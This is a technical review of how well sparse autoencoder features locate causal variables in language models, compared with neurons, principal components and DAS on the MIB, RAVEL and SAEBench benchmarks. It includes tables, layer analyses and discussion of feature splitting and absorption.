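$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

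Here $z_i$ is the encoder's raw match for feature $i$, and $\theta_i$ is a threshold learned separately for each feature. A feature above its threshold keeps its full strength, which should reduce the shrinkage that the standard loss causes.

Llama Scope is a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the top-$k$ design that OpenAI used for GPT-2 small and then converted to JumpReLU. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope were both trained on general text, not on MIB's prompts.

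### SAE features against neurons

The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over all layers, with the score at the method's best layer in brackets. The masks over neurons, principal components and SAE features are all trained on the outcomes of swaps, and the SAE swap keeps the base input's reconstruction error.

| Model and variable | SAE features | Neurons | Principal components | DAS | Full-vector swap |
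|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 64 (72) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 75 (85) | 48 (62) |
| Gemma, country | 49 (56) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 57 (67) | 49 (57) |
| Gemma, language | 53 (59) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 62 (70) | 45 (56) |
| Llama, continent | 64 (72) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 75 (83) | 53 (62) |
| Llama, country | 50 (57) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 58 (64) | 47 (53) |
| Llama, language | 55 (57) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 63 (70) | 47 (57) |
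| Gemma, carry | 32 (44) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) | 29 (35) |
| Llama, carry | 38 (55) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 54 (65) | 35 (45) |
| Gemma, MCQA letter | 73 (90) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 95 (97) | 61 (100) |
| Gemma, MCQA position | 51 (65) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 77 (93) | 44 (77) |
| Llama, MCQA letter | 80 (99) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 94 (100) | 77 (100) |
| Llama, MCQA position | 58 (65) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 77 (91) | 46 (68) |
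| Gemma, ARC letter | 70 (89) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 88 (94) | 63 (100) |
| Gemma, ARC position | 54 (70) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 76 (88) | 43 (74) |
| Llama, ARC letter | 74 (94) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 88 (99) | 68 (100) |
| Llama, ARC position | 55 (67) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 74 (84) | 47 (72) |
| Average of the 16 | 57.5 (69.4) | 64.4 (75.9) | 57.3 (73.5) | 71.5 (80.3) | 50.1 (69.9) |

When scores are averaged across layers, neurons score higher than SAE features in all 16 rows, by 7 points on average. DAS scores a further 7 points above neurons.

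At the best layer, SAE features lead in three rows (Gemma's continent, language and carry), by one point each. They trail in the other rows, and the average deficit is 6.5 points. Picking the best of 26 layers for Gemma or 32 for Llama favors scores that are high by chance, so a one-point lead is weak evidence of an advantage.

Individual gaps on multiple choice are also noisy. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists only 50 questions in each MCQA test split. With three source prompts per question, a single layer's score has a standard error of about 4 points. The 19-point gap on Gemma's answer position is too large to be noise of this kind, but the 8-point gap on Llama's might be partly noise. Neurons score higher in all 16 layer averages, which is better evidence than the size of any one gap, although the rows aren't independent because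 many share a dictionary.

The SAEs' deficit is about 3 points on the city attributes, 9 on MCQA and 11.5 on ARC. City scores have less room to differ, since DAS averages only 65% there, but the SAEs' shortfall is still smaller on the city attributes after correcting for this. SAE features get about three quarters of the improvement over the full-vector swap that neurons get on the city attributes, and less than half on the multiple-choice tasks.

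The small gap on cities is not much of a success for SAEs, however. For "country", their layer averages are 49% and 50%, which is what a clean full-vector swap would score on these questions. For "language", their best layers score 3 points higher than the full-vector swap's on Gemma and the same on Llama. SAEs clearly beat the full-vector swap only on "continent", where their best layer scores 72% against 62% in both models.

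Gemma Scope and Llama Scope come from different teams and cover different model families, but their features score below neurons by nearly the same amount, 6.5 points on Gemma and just over 7 on Llama. A flaw in one of the collections is therefore unlikely to fully explain the gap.

### Are SAE features the worst option?

Mueller and colleagues' table only partly supports their summary that SAE features are worse than every option except the full-vector swap.

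Averaged over layers, SAE features score higher than principal components on all six city attributes, by one to three points. They also score higher in three of the four MCQA rows, by as much as 16 points. On ARC, principal components score higher in every row, by 8 to 17 points. These differences nearly cancel, so the two methods average 57.5% and 57.3% over the 16 rows.

The large SAE lead on MCQA may have more to do with how little data the task provides. Principal components come from a sample of activation vectors, and a sample of 300 vectors can yield at most 300 directions. If Mueller and colleagues computed the components from MCQA's 110 training questions and their source prompts, most of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activation vectors would have been unavailable to the mask. SAEs don't have this limit because they learn their directions from much more text. On ARC, which has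 about 20 times as many training questions as MCQA, principal components do about as well as neurons.

The best-layer scores fit the paper's summary better. Principal components average 73.5% and SAE features 69.4%, and the SAE is ahead in only four rows, all of them city attributes. The full-vector swap, which doesn't select anything, averages 69.9%. SAE features therefore score lowest along with the full-vector swap at the best layer, although they tie with principal components when scores are averaged across layers.

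### Where copying the whole vector works better

In every multiple-choice row, the full-vector swap scores higher at its best layer than the SAE does at its best layer. This could easily happen for the letter, because copying the whole vector is the ideal edit. It is more surprising for the position, where the full-vector swap reaches 77% on Gemma's MCQA questions and the SAE reaches 65%.

A full-vector swap would score about 33% on position if it carried over the source's letter or had no effect. A score of 77% therefore means that, at that layer, the vector carries the position and the model has mostly not yet looked up the letter.

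The choice of layer doesn't explain the SAE features' lower score either. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), which tests an alternative to SAEs on MIB, lists scores for each layer. SAE features, principal components and neurons all do best on this variable at layer 17 of Gemma, scoring 65%, 78% and 82%.

One explanation is that some of the information about the correct option's position may be in the SAE's error, which the swap leaves at its base value. Features that represent which quiz option is right would do little to reduce an SAE's training loss on general text.

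The other is poor selection. With only about 40 updates on MCQA, the mask may leave out some of the features that encode the position, even if the dictionary contains them all.

The SAE's shortfall doesn't come only from trouble separating variables, because it also appears for the answer letter, where nothing has to be separated. On Gemma, the SAE's best layer scores 90% on MCQA and 89% on ARC for the letter, while the full-vector swap scores 100% on both. Either the mask left out features that should have been swapped, or the features don't carry enough of the letter. On Llama's MCQA questions, the SAE reaches 99%, so Llama Scope's dictionary does carry the letter at some layer.

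Swapping every SAE feature at layer 17 would distinguish the two explanations. A score near 77% for the position would suggest that the mask, not the dictionary, lowers the score, while a score near 65% would suggest that the reconstruction does. The published table doesn't include this experiment, though it requires no training.

### No method finds the carry

If the base is "17+25=" and the source is "30+47=", swapping in the source's carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. On Gemma, every method gets fewer than half of these swaps right. DAS is the worst of the trained methods, averaging 31% and reaching 35% at its best layer.

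DAS can't serve as an upper bound for the carry variable in Gemma, because the neuron mask outperformed it, reaching 43% at its best layer. A set of neurons spans a subspace that DAS could in principle have learned, so DAS must have trained badly or had too few dimensions. The full-vector swap can't serve as a check either, because it makes the model answer 77, the source's sum, even if the vector contains the carry.

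It is therefore unclear whether Gemma has a carry variable where Mueller and colleagues looked. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025) argues that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, and such a model could get 42 without representing the carry separately. If Gemma works this way, the proposed account is wrong and the low scores are correct. The carry could also exist at a token nobody tested, or in a form that no single subspace captures.

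Llama differs slightly, with DAS reaching 65% at its best layer and the full-vector swap only 45%. This suggests that Llama has something like a carry, at least for some sums. The SAE reaches 55%, the neuron mask 58% and principal components 56%. Averaged across layers, though, the neuron mask leads the SAE by 9 points, the largest gap outside multiple choice.

SAE features lead neurons at the best layer in three rows, including the Gemma carry row, where they score 44% to the neurons' 43%. Principal components also score 44%. Because there is no sign that the carry variable is there, this lead is not evidence for SAE features.

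### The 2025 shared task

Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop organisers invited researchers to submit better methods to MIB. Arad and colleagues report that only one team entered the causal variable track, submitting two extensions of DAS and no SAE.

The team's non-linear version takes $x$, the mix of base and source coordinates that DAS builds, and sends it through a small network during training:

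$$h = \mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d h)$$

$W_u$ and $W_d$ are trained matrices, and GeLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. A simpler version, called orthogonal, applies only the tanh.

On the city questions with Llama, the simpler version averaged 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, 9 to 12 points above DAS. On answer position in the MCQA questions with Llama, the non-linear version scored 81% and DAS 77%. Accuracy on the carry didn't improve, with the orthogonal version scoring 53% on Llama and DAS 54%.

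With flexible methods like these, a sufficiently expressive map can locate almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. Arad and colleagues discuss this problem with reference to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). For example, the map could learn to work out the continent from whatever identifies the city, then return a vector that makes the model say "Asia". The swap would succeed even though the map, rather than the model, had computed the continent. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone concludes that these methods found variables the model uses.

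The problem may be mild here. On Llama's city attributes, the more expressive version did no better than the simple one, although a map that did the computation itself should have benefited from the extra capacity. Arad and colleagues also say that the small network is active only in training. If the swaps they scored used only the learned rotation, the gains came from finding a better linear subspace than ordinary DAS had found. MIB's DAS scores would then understate what a linear subspace can do, and the SAEs would be further from the achievable score than the table suggests. On Llama's country questions, for example, SAE features average 50%, DAS 58% and the two new versions 70%.

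This problem affects SAEs less than it affects trained non-linear maps. An SAE's encoder is also non-linear, but it is fixed before anyone specifies the variable, and the mask can only choose among existing directions. A high SAE score would therefore be stronger evidence of a real variable than the same score from a trained non-linear map.

### Another method that learns without labels

The MIB leaderboard remains open to submissions. Shafran and colleagues report newer results from MIB's published code in an ICML 2026 paper. Like the SAE approach, their method learns a decomposition without labels and then trains a mask to select from it, so it is more comparable to SAEs than DAS is.

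The method is a mixture of factor analysers, or MFA. An SAE describes every vector with one global list of directions. MFA instead treats the vectors as a collection of regions and models a vector $x$ in region $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are a few directions along which vectors in that region vary, $z$ holds the position along them, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Swapping a variable can mean moving the base vector to the source's region, changing its position within a region, or both.

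Shafran and colleagues compared MFA with the SAE on the three city attributes and MCQA's answer position, in both Gemma and Llama. At each method's best layer, MFA beat the SAE in all eight cases, by 4 to 15 points. It also beat the neuron mask in five of the eight. For "continent" on Gemma, MFA scored 86%, DAS 84%, the SAE 72% and the neuron mask 70%.

The comparison favours MFA in two ways. Shafran and colleagues fitted it to activations from the MIB tasks' own training prompts, while the SAEs were trained on general text. They also tried several settings for MFA and reported the one that scored best on the validation questions. The advantage in training data could be large. On the city attributes, a factor analyser with only one region scored as well as the full mixture, so the regions can't explain the difference there. MFA more likely benefited from learning a small number of directions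 from prompts about cities.

Having fewer directions also makes selection easier. In the city tasks, MFA had at most 50 regions with at most 20 directions each, so its mask had far fewer entries to learn than a mask over an SAE with thousands of features. Part of the SAEs' deficit may therefore come from training the mask, but it is equally possible that the SAEs never learned good directions for these variables.

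Answer position was harder for the simpler versions. The single factor analyser scored 35% on both models, about what an edit that changes nothing would get, while the full mixture scored 80% on Gemma and 71% on Llama. Using the centres of the regions without the directions inside them lowered Gemma's score to 39%. So a method without labels can find the position fairly well, but it needs to describe the vectors in more detail than the simpler versions do.

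An obvious next experiment is to train an SAE on the same prompts as MFA and select its features with the same mask. The original RAVEL study trained its SAEs on sentences about the right kind of entity, and they still did worse than neurons, but it chose their features with a classifier rather than a mask. None of the studies discussed here tests an SAE on MIB with both task-specific training and a mask.

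### Variables that nobody named in advance

One reasonable defence of SAEs against these results is that, unlike DAS, they don't need anyone to propose a variable first. An SAE produces thousands of candidate features, and a researcher can look through them and notice a variable that nobody had thought to propose. MIB doesn't measure this use of SAEs, because it scores only variables that its designers wrote down beforehand.

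This explains why SAE features should do worse than DAS, but not why they do worse than neurons. Neurons are also fixed before anyone chooses a variable, and Mueller and colleagues select both neurons and SAE features with the same kind of mask.

The defence also assumes that a researcher browsing the dictionary would find features that the mask can't select. For the continent, the mask can select any set of features that a person picks by reading their descriptions, and it is also trained on whether each swap worked. A person could still do better if the mask was trained badly, which is a real possibility on the tasks with very short training runs.

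SAEs may still represent other variables more cleanly than these. The variables in MIB are ones that make sense to people, such as a city's country. Some SAE features might correspond closely to variables that the model uses but that no one would have guessed. To test this, one could take a random sample of SAE features, write down the variable that each one suggests, construct base and source prompts for it, and run the swaps. Neurons would need the same treatment, with variables suggested by their own activity, because testing only the variables suggested by SAE features would favor the SAE.

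MIB's evidence favours neurons over the public SAEs for locating a variable chosen in advance. This holds even on MCQA, where SAEs ought to help most because the task has only 110 training questions and the SAEs have already learned from a huge amount of other text. Neurons averaged 75% on MCQA and SAE features 66%, while DAS averaged 86% using the same 110 questions.

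## How results change with layer and token position

A swap tests one vector, at one token and one layer, and the model may use a variable only at that location. In "Paris is in the continent of", the model first gathers facts about Paris at the city's token. Some layers later, attention carries the answer to the last token, "of", where the model predicts the next word. After that, changing the vector at "Paris" has little effect, even though the model still represents the continent at "of".

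SAE scores can also change with depth because researchers train a separate SAE for each layer, and one layer's dictionary may be better than another's. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports that Joseph Bloom's SAEs all have the same dictionary size, but the average number of active features rises from 5 in the first layer to 70 in the ninth. DAS helps separate this effect from changes in the model's own representations, since it learns a new subspace at every layer. If the SAE score changes between layers but the DAS score doesn't, the change comes from the dictionary or the choice of features.

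### The city token in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger swap only at the city's token. DAS separates country from continent there with a score of about 95% through the first seven of GPT-2 small's 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11), but its score falls after layer 7. They attribute the fall to the model moving its knowledge of the city to other tokens. A low SAE score at the city's token in layer 9 is therefore weak evidence against the SAE.

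Layers 1 and 5 are both early enough for a fair comparison. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent.

| Features | Country, layer 1 | Country, layer 5 | Continent, layer 1 | Continent, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 | 72 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, e2e | 54 | 44 | 52 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE, e2e+ds | 59 | 44 | 57 | 40 |

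The paper's main table and appendix label the two Apollo SAEs at layer 5 in opposite ways, but the SAEs score within a point of each other.

Bloom's SAE improves by about 20 points between the two layers, the OpenAI SAE loses 3, and both Apollo SAEs lose at least 10. Bloom's gain doesn't show that its features separate country from continent any better. In the country swaps, country accuracy rises from 49% to 79%, but continent accuracy rises only from 36% to 48%, roughly what replacing the whole vector would give. The gain seems to come from the SAE breaking fewer answers. At both layers, it scores below the 73% or so that a trivial edit would probably get on these pairs of cities.

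The Apollo SAEs change in the opposite direction. Their swap scores fall from layer 1 to layer 5, even though the model can answer more of the city questions from their rebuilt vectors at layer 5. After a country swap at layer 5, the continent stays correct only 22% of the time. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee features that can be swapped separately. The Apollo features may mix country and continent more at layer 5, or the model may perform poorly on a code that combines two cities.

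### Accuracy from the rebuilt vector alone

Chaudhary and Geiger also replaced the city's vector with the SAE's reconstruction, without swapping anything, and counted how often the model still answered correctly. These are the percentages for the two SAE collections that cover every layer:

| Layer | Bloom, country | Bloom, continent | OpenAI, country | OpenAI, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 89 | 96 | 96 |
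| 1 | 56 | 47 | 95 | 95 |
| 3 | 71 | 78 | 92 | 89 |
| 5 | 77 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| 7 | 88 | 77 | 79 | 70 |
| 9 | 67 | 51 | 91 | 96 |
| 10 | 23 | 3 | 97 | 98 |
| 11 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The percentages are exact multiples of 1/112 for country and 1/128 for continent, so the samples probably had only 112 and 128 examples. Differences of a few percentage points between neighbouring layers could therefore be due to chance.

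The OpenAI SAE's accuracy on country stays between 79% and 97% from layer 0 to layer 10, with the lowest value at layer 7. Its reconstruction error grows at every step, from 103 at layer 0 to 3,297 at layer 10, but accuracy recovers after layer 7. This fits the DAS curve. By layer 10, most of the information the model uses from the city's token has already moved to the last token, so damage to the city's vector matters less, which partly explains high scores at late layers.

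Bloom's SAE does much worse at layer 10, where its error is about 533,000, roughly 160 times the OpenAI SAE's. One more attention block reads the city's token after that point, and a vector so far from the original can evidently disturb it. At layer 8, Bloom's error is only 11 times the OpenAI SAE's, and the model answers 86% of the country questions correctly with either SAE.

The perfect scores at layer 11 are uninformative. The model computes its answer from the vector at the last token, and no attention block comes after layer 11 to carry information there from the city's token. Replacing the city's vector with random numbers would therefore also score 100%, and any swap at that token has no effect on the answer. Bloom's error is even larger at this layer, about 847,000, but causes no wrong answers.

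### The Apollo dictionary that loses everything

At layer 1, the model answers only one of 112 country questions (about 1%) when given the vector rebuilt by the e2e+ds Apollo SAE. But when that SAE's country features are swapped, it gives the source city's country 86% of the time.

The low scores of Bloom's SAE suggest that the experiment dropped the SAE's reconstruction error in the swap, although keeping it would explain the 86%. Two of the SAEs give further evidence that it was dropped, because their country accuracy after a country swap closely follows the accuracy from the rebuilt vector, as one would expect if the model only ever received the decoder's output. For the OpenAI SAE, both accuracies are 95% at layer 1 and 88% at layer 5. For Bloom's, accuracy after the swap is 49% at layer 1 and 79% at layer 5, and accuracy from the rebuilt vector is 56% and 77%.

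The 1% figure is more likely to be the mistake, because the versions of this SAE for layers 5 and 9 keep 83% and 88% of the country answers. The e2e SAE also keeps 67% at layer 1, even though its reconstruction error is slightly larger. The published numbers aren't enough to confirm that the 1% is wrong, so the layer 1 results for this SAE deserve little weight.

### Country and the other facts in Llama 2

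Llama 2 7B takes more layers to separate facts about a city. Huang and colleagues trained multi-task DAS, the strongest method on RAVEL, to find the country at each layer. In the early layers, the features it finds don't work for new cities, so their Cause score is low. From layer 8, swapping these features changes the country fairly reliably. But the Isolation score at that layer is only about 0.5, so a swap that moves Paris to Japan often changes its other attributes too. The Isolation score rises to about 0.8 by layer 16, halfway through the model, where the Disentangle score is highest.

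Tokenisation may explain part of the delay. Llama 2 splits "Paris" into two tokens, and Huang and colleagues make their swaps at the second, "is". The embedding of "is" contains nothing about the city, so attention has to bring in information from the first token before the model can work out anything about Paris at the second.

The 40 cities used with GPT-2 small were all single tokens, and the same cities appeared in training and testing. Both conditions make it easier for DAS to succeed early, because an early layer can distinguish 40 familiar tokens before the model has a country variable that would work for any city. So DAS's flat 95% from the first layers of GPT-2 small doesn't contradict its slower rise in Llama 2.

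Huang and colleagues report each method's highest score across layers but plot scores by layer only for multi-task DAS, so RAVEL doesn't show whether SAE features improve over the same layers.

### Layer averages and best layers in MIB

For most of MIB's tasks, Mueller and colleagues try a few token positions at each layer and keep the best score. They report the average of these scores over layers and the score at the best layer.

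Methods can rank differently by their best-layer score than by their average across layers. Suppose one method scores 90% at four of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers and 50% at the rest, while another scores 65% at every layer. The first has the higher best-layer score, but the second has the higher average (65% against 56%). The first method gives stronger evidence that the model holds the variable in a particular place, though the second would be more useful to someone who had to pick a layer without knowing where to look.

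An average over layers includes those where the variable is absent from the tested tokens and no method can succeed, which shrinks the gaps between methods. Using the best layer avoids this but can favor a method that scored well by chance. SAE features score about 7 points below neurons whichever measure is used.

On Gemma's country questions, DAS does best at layers 18 and 19 when the source prompt asks about one of the city's attributes. When the source is a Wikipedia sentence that mentions the city, the scores are lower, and the clearest signal is at the city's last token in the middle layers. A plausible reason is that the city's country may be represented at the last token of a question about the city but doesn't need to be at the last token of a Wikipedia sentence. The best place for a swap therefore depends on the source prompt as well as the model.

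In the multiple-choice task, the location of a variable moves between tokens. On Gemma, DAS finds the position of the right answer in the middle layers, first at the token for the correct option's letter and then at the last token of the prompt. For the letter itself, the full-vector swap scores 100% at its best layer, but this is uninformative because the output depends only on the last layer's vector at the last token. GPT-2 small's perfect scores at layer 11 are equally uninformative, for the opposite reason.

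A clean layer pattern can also come from a different variable than the one being tested. On two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, DAS seems to find the carried 1 at the last token in the middle layers when the source prompt differs from the base only in the carry. With base "17+75=" and source "11+71=", the answers are 92 and 82. Copying the carry should turn 92 into 82, but so would copying the tens digit of the answer. Mueller and colleagues think DAS found the tens digit. When they used random source prompts, where copying the carry and copying the tens digit predict different answers, DAS failed completely. Half of the test uses random sources, so DAS's 65% at its best layer on Llama is much weaker evidence for a carry variable than it appears.

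### Deleting single-token features at every depth

A much larger study, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measures how depth affects what a feature does. It uses simpler features, each active almost entirely on one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles", so it is clear in advance which output to watch.

The study covers 3.9 million features in six models: GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. It compares three families of SAE. One combines Gemma Scope with Bloom's SAEs, another is Llama Scope, and the third uses BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of inputs. For the deletion experiments, Cho and colleagues picked features whose decoder direction lies much closer to one token's embedding than to any other. Wherever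 such a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the model's vector:

$$x' = x - f_i\, d_i$$

Deleting a feature is the swap with the source value set to zero and the reconstruction error kept. The experiment used 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and measured the change in the logit of the feature's own token, the score the model gives that token before turning scores into probabilities. The control deleted random features of similar strength from the same SAE.

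Deleting a single-token feature lowered its token's logit significantly more than deleting a random feature did in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE that cover nearly every layer. The result was weakest for Gemma 3 1B with Gemma Scope, where the difference was significant in 9 of 26 layers. A significant effect can still be tiny. For Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, the median change in the logit was -0.0024, which lowers the token's odds against any other token by about a quarter of one percent.

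The average effect was larger in late layers. The table compares the first and last quarter of the layers. "Disruption" is the study's measure of how much a deletion changes the next-token predictions decoded directly from each later layer.

| Model and SAEs | Logit change, early | Logit change, late | Disruption, early | Disruption, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | -0.006 | -0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |
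| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | -0.020 | -0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | -0.070 | -0.229 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | -0.010 | -0.043 | 400 | 100 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that early features matter by influencing later layers, while late features act directly on the output. The evidence for late features is good, but the evidence for early features is harder to interpret because the study describes disruption as a total, and an early layer has more layers after it to disrupt. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about seven to nine times as many later layers as one in the last quarter. If the measure is a plain sum, that difference alone could produce the gap in three of the four rows. Only the 16-fold gap for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B is clearly larger than the difference in layer count.

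Because the direct effect rises with depth, choosing features by how much they change the next word tends to favour late layers. For a city's continent, however, the swaps work in the early and middle layers, at the city's token.

In GPT-2 small, 331 of the 364 single-token features are in layer 0, and only 17 are in layer 1. This suggests that Bloom's SAEs have few single-city features after layer 0, although the criteria for a single-token feature are strict and some city features may not meet them. Single-city features, which tie a city's country to its continent, are therefore unlikely to explain the low score of Bloom's SAE at layer 1.

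Llama 3.1 8B doesn't follow the depth pattern. Its average logit change is largest at layer 1, at -1.83. From layer 2 to layer 29 the change varies between about -0.3 and -1.0 without growing, and at layer 30 it is -0.11. Some of the layer 1 effect comes from the direction of the features. The closest comparison features that are not single-token also lowered the logit there, by 1.32, although they are less well aligned with the token's embedding. Gemma 2 9B follows the pattern, with its largest change, -0.62, at layer 39 of 42. A layer that suits one model's SAEs may be a poor choice in another, even for features as simple as these.

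## How results change with dictionary size, sparsity and training method

Researchers have run the swap tests on dictionaries that differ in size, in the rule that limits how many features are active, and in what they are trained to preserve.

| Study and model | Dictionary | What limits the active features | What training preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, Llama 2 7B | Huang and colleagues' own, 16,384 features | L1 penalty | The activation vector |
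| GPT-2 small | Bloom, 24,576 features | L1 penalty | The activation vector |
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI | Only the $k$ strongest stay on | The activation vector |
| GPT-2 small | Apollo, e2e | L1 penalty | The model's output |
| GPT-2 small | Apollo, e2e+ds | L1 penalty | The output and later activations |
| MIB, Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope, 16,384 features or more | A learned threshold per feature | The activation vector |
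| MIB, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | The $k$ strongest, later converted to thresholds | The activation vector |

These studies can't show the separate effects of dictionary size, sparsity and training method. Chaudhary and Geiger compared four SAEs that differ in several ways at once, so the OpenAI SAE's lead could come from its size, its top-$k$ rule or its training data. In MIB, the model changes whenever the SAE collection does. Mueller and colleagues name the Gemma Scope collection, whose dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B range from 16,384 features to about a million.

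According to Neuronpedia, the small dictionary *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* has about 80 active features per token at layer 12 and captures 75% of the variance in the activation vectors. Running Gemma on the reconstructed vectors raises its next-token loss only from 2.94 to 3.05, while deleting the vectors raises it to 12.44. Predicting ordinary text evidently doesn't require most of the variance the dictionary misses, but answering a question about a particular city might.

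The sparsity of the GPT-2 dictionaries is less clear. Bloom's SAEs average at most 70 active features per token, or 0.3% of the dictionary. Chaudhary and Geiger report figures for Bloom's layer 1 SAE that imply about 340 to 490 active features, or 1.4% to 2%, probably because they counted every feature that was active for any city in a batch.

### What can happen to "continent" in a larger dictionary

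A larger dictionary usually rebuilds a vector better because it has more directions to build it from, but the extra features may not stand for new concepts. Bricken and colleagues found that one feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower features in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. For example, their small dictionary had one feature for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits), while a larger one had separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

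Splitting does little harm to a swap if the narrower features differ only in ways that the test ignores. If "Europe" splits into one feature for European cities in news articles and another for European cities in travel guides, the mask only has to select both. Splitting causes problems when a feature splits along another attribute in the test, such as the country.

Suppose a city's vector is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for its continent and one for its country. A dictionary with separate continent and country features can reconstruct the vector using two active features of strength 1, so the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. A dictionary with one feature per country, pointing along the sum of the country and continent directions, can reconstruct it using a single feature of strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which gives a lower loss. The combined dictionary also has fewer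 features: 158 instead of 164 for RAVEL's 158 countries and 6 continents.

A related problem is feature absorption, which Karvonen and colleagues say can arise whenever one concept implies another, as India implies Asia. An SAE can use one fewer active feature on text about India by learning one feature for India and another for "Asia except India". The India feature's direction then has to include the part for Asia.

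The table shows how each kind of dictionary affects a swap of Tokyo's continent into Paris, which should leave the country as France.

| Dictionary | Active for Paris | Active for Tokyo | Features swapped | Continent after | Country after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | Europe, France | Asia, Japan | Europe, Asia | Asia | France |
| One feature per country | France-in-Europe | Japan-in-Asia | Both | Asia | Japan |
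| France absorbs Europe | France-in-Europe | Asia, Japan | Europe, Asia | Europe and Asia | France |

With one feature per country, a mask must either swap the two features, which changes both attributes, or leave them alone, which changes neither. Either choice gives a Disentangle score of 50%, so no mask can succeed.

When the France feature has absorbed Europe, the swap adds Asia but can't remove Europe. Swapping the France feature too would correct the continent but also remove the country. Absorption causes this failure only for some inputs, so a swap from Tokyo into Madrid still works if the Europe feature is active for Madrid.

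A gap at either city is enough to make a swap fail, so even a modest rate of absorption could make a noticeable number of swaps fail. Neuronpedia gives the Gemma Scope dictionary above an absorption score of 0.08, measured on features for the first letter of a word. If the dictionary's continent features had gaps for 8% of cities, about 15% of swaps would involve at least one affected city, since $1 - 0.92^2 \approx 0.15$.

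### Eight sizes for one layer of GPT-2 small

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the cleanest comparison of dictionary sizes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with the same data and sparsity penalty, changing only the number of features. Deleting the layer's activation vector raises the model's loss, and "loss recovered" is the share of that increase avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead.

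| Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Reconstruction improves with each increase in dictionary size, but by less each time. Going from 768 to 1,536 features lowers the error by 0.50, and the last doubling lowers it by 0.07.

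Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time, to find out what the added features do. If the reconstruction error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so inserting the feature duplicated it. Features that lowered the error usually had directions with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to the nearest one in the smaller SAE. The 1,536-feature SAE had 657 of these relative to the 768-feature one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

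A small dictionary may lack a variable, and enlarging it can help. But some features in larger dictionaries closely resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggested that each was a combination. Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. This "meta-SAE" describes each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others.

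The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is far from complete. But the parts carry information about the features. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Leask and colleagues didn't run swaps, but a feature for Einstein would fail one. RAVEL includes questions about Nobel laureates' fields and countries of birth, and turning off an Einstein feature while turning on another laureate's would change both answers instead of just one. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives the right units for every purpose, and advise trying several sizes on the task at hand.

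### The SAEBench version of the RAVEL test

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues varied dictionary size, sparsity and training method while keeping a swap test fixed. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, with between 20 and 1,000 of them active.

Their RAVEL test keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model does best, and swaps features at the last token of the entity's name. The mask trains for two passes over 7,000 examples and is tested on another 3,000. In half of the training examples the swap should change the answer, and in the other half it shouldn't. The temperature falls from 1 to 0.0001, at which point a single update of 0.001 to a switch's parameter can move the switch from half open to 99.995% open. The last few updates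 can therefore still flip features whose parameters are near zero.

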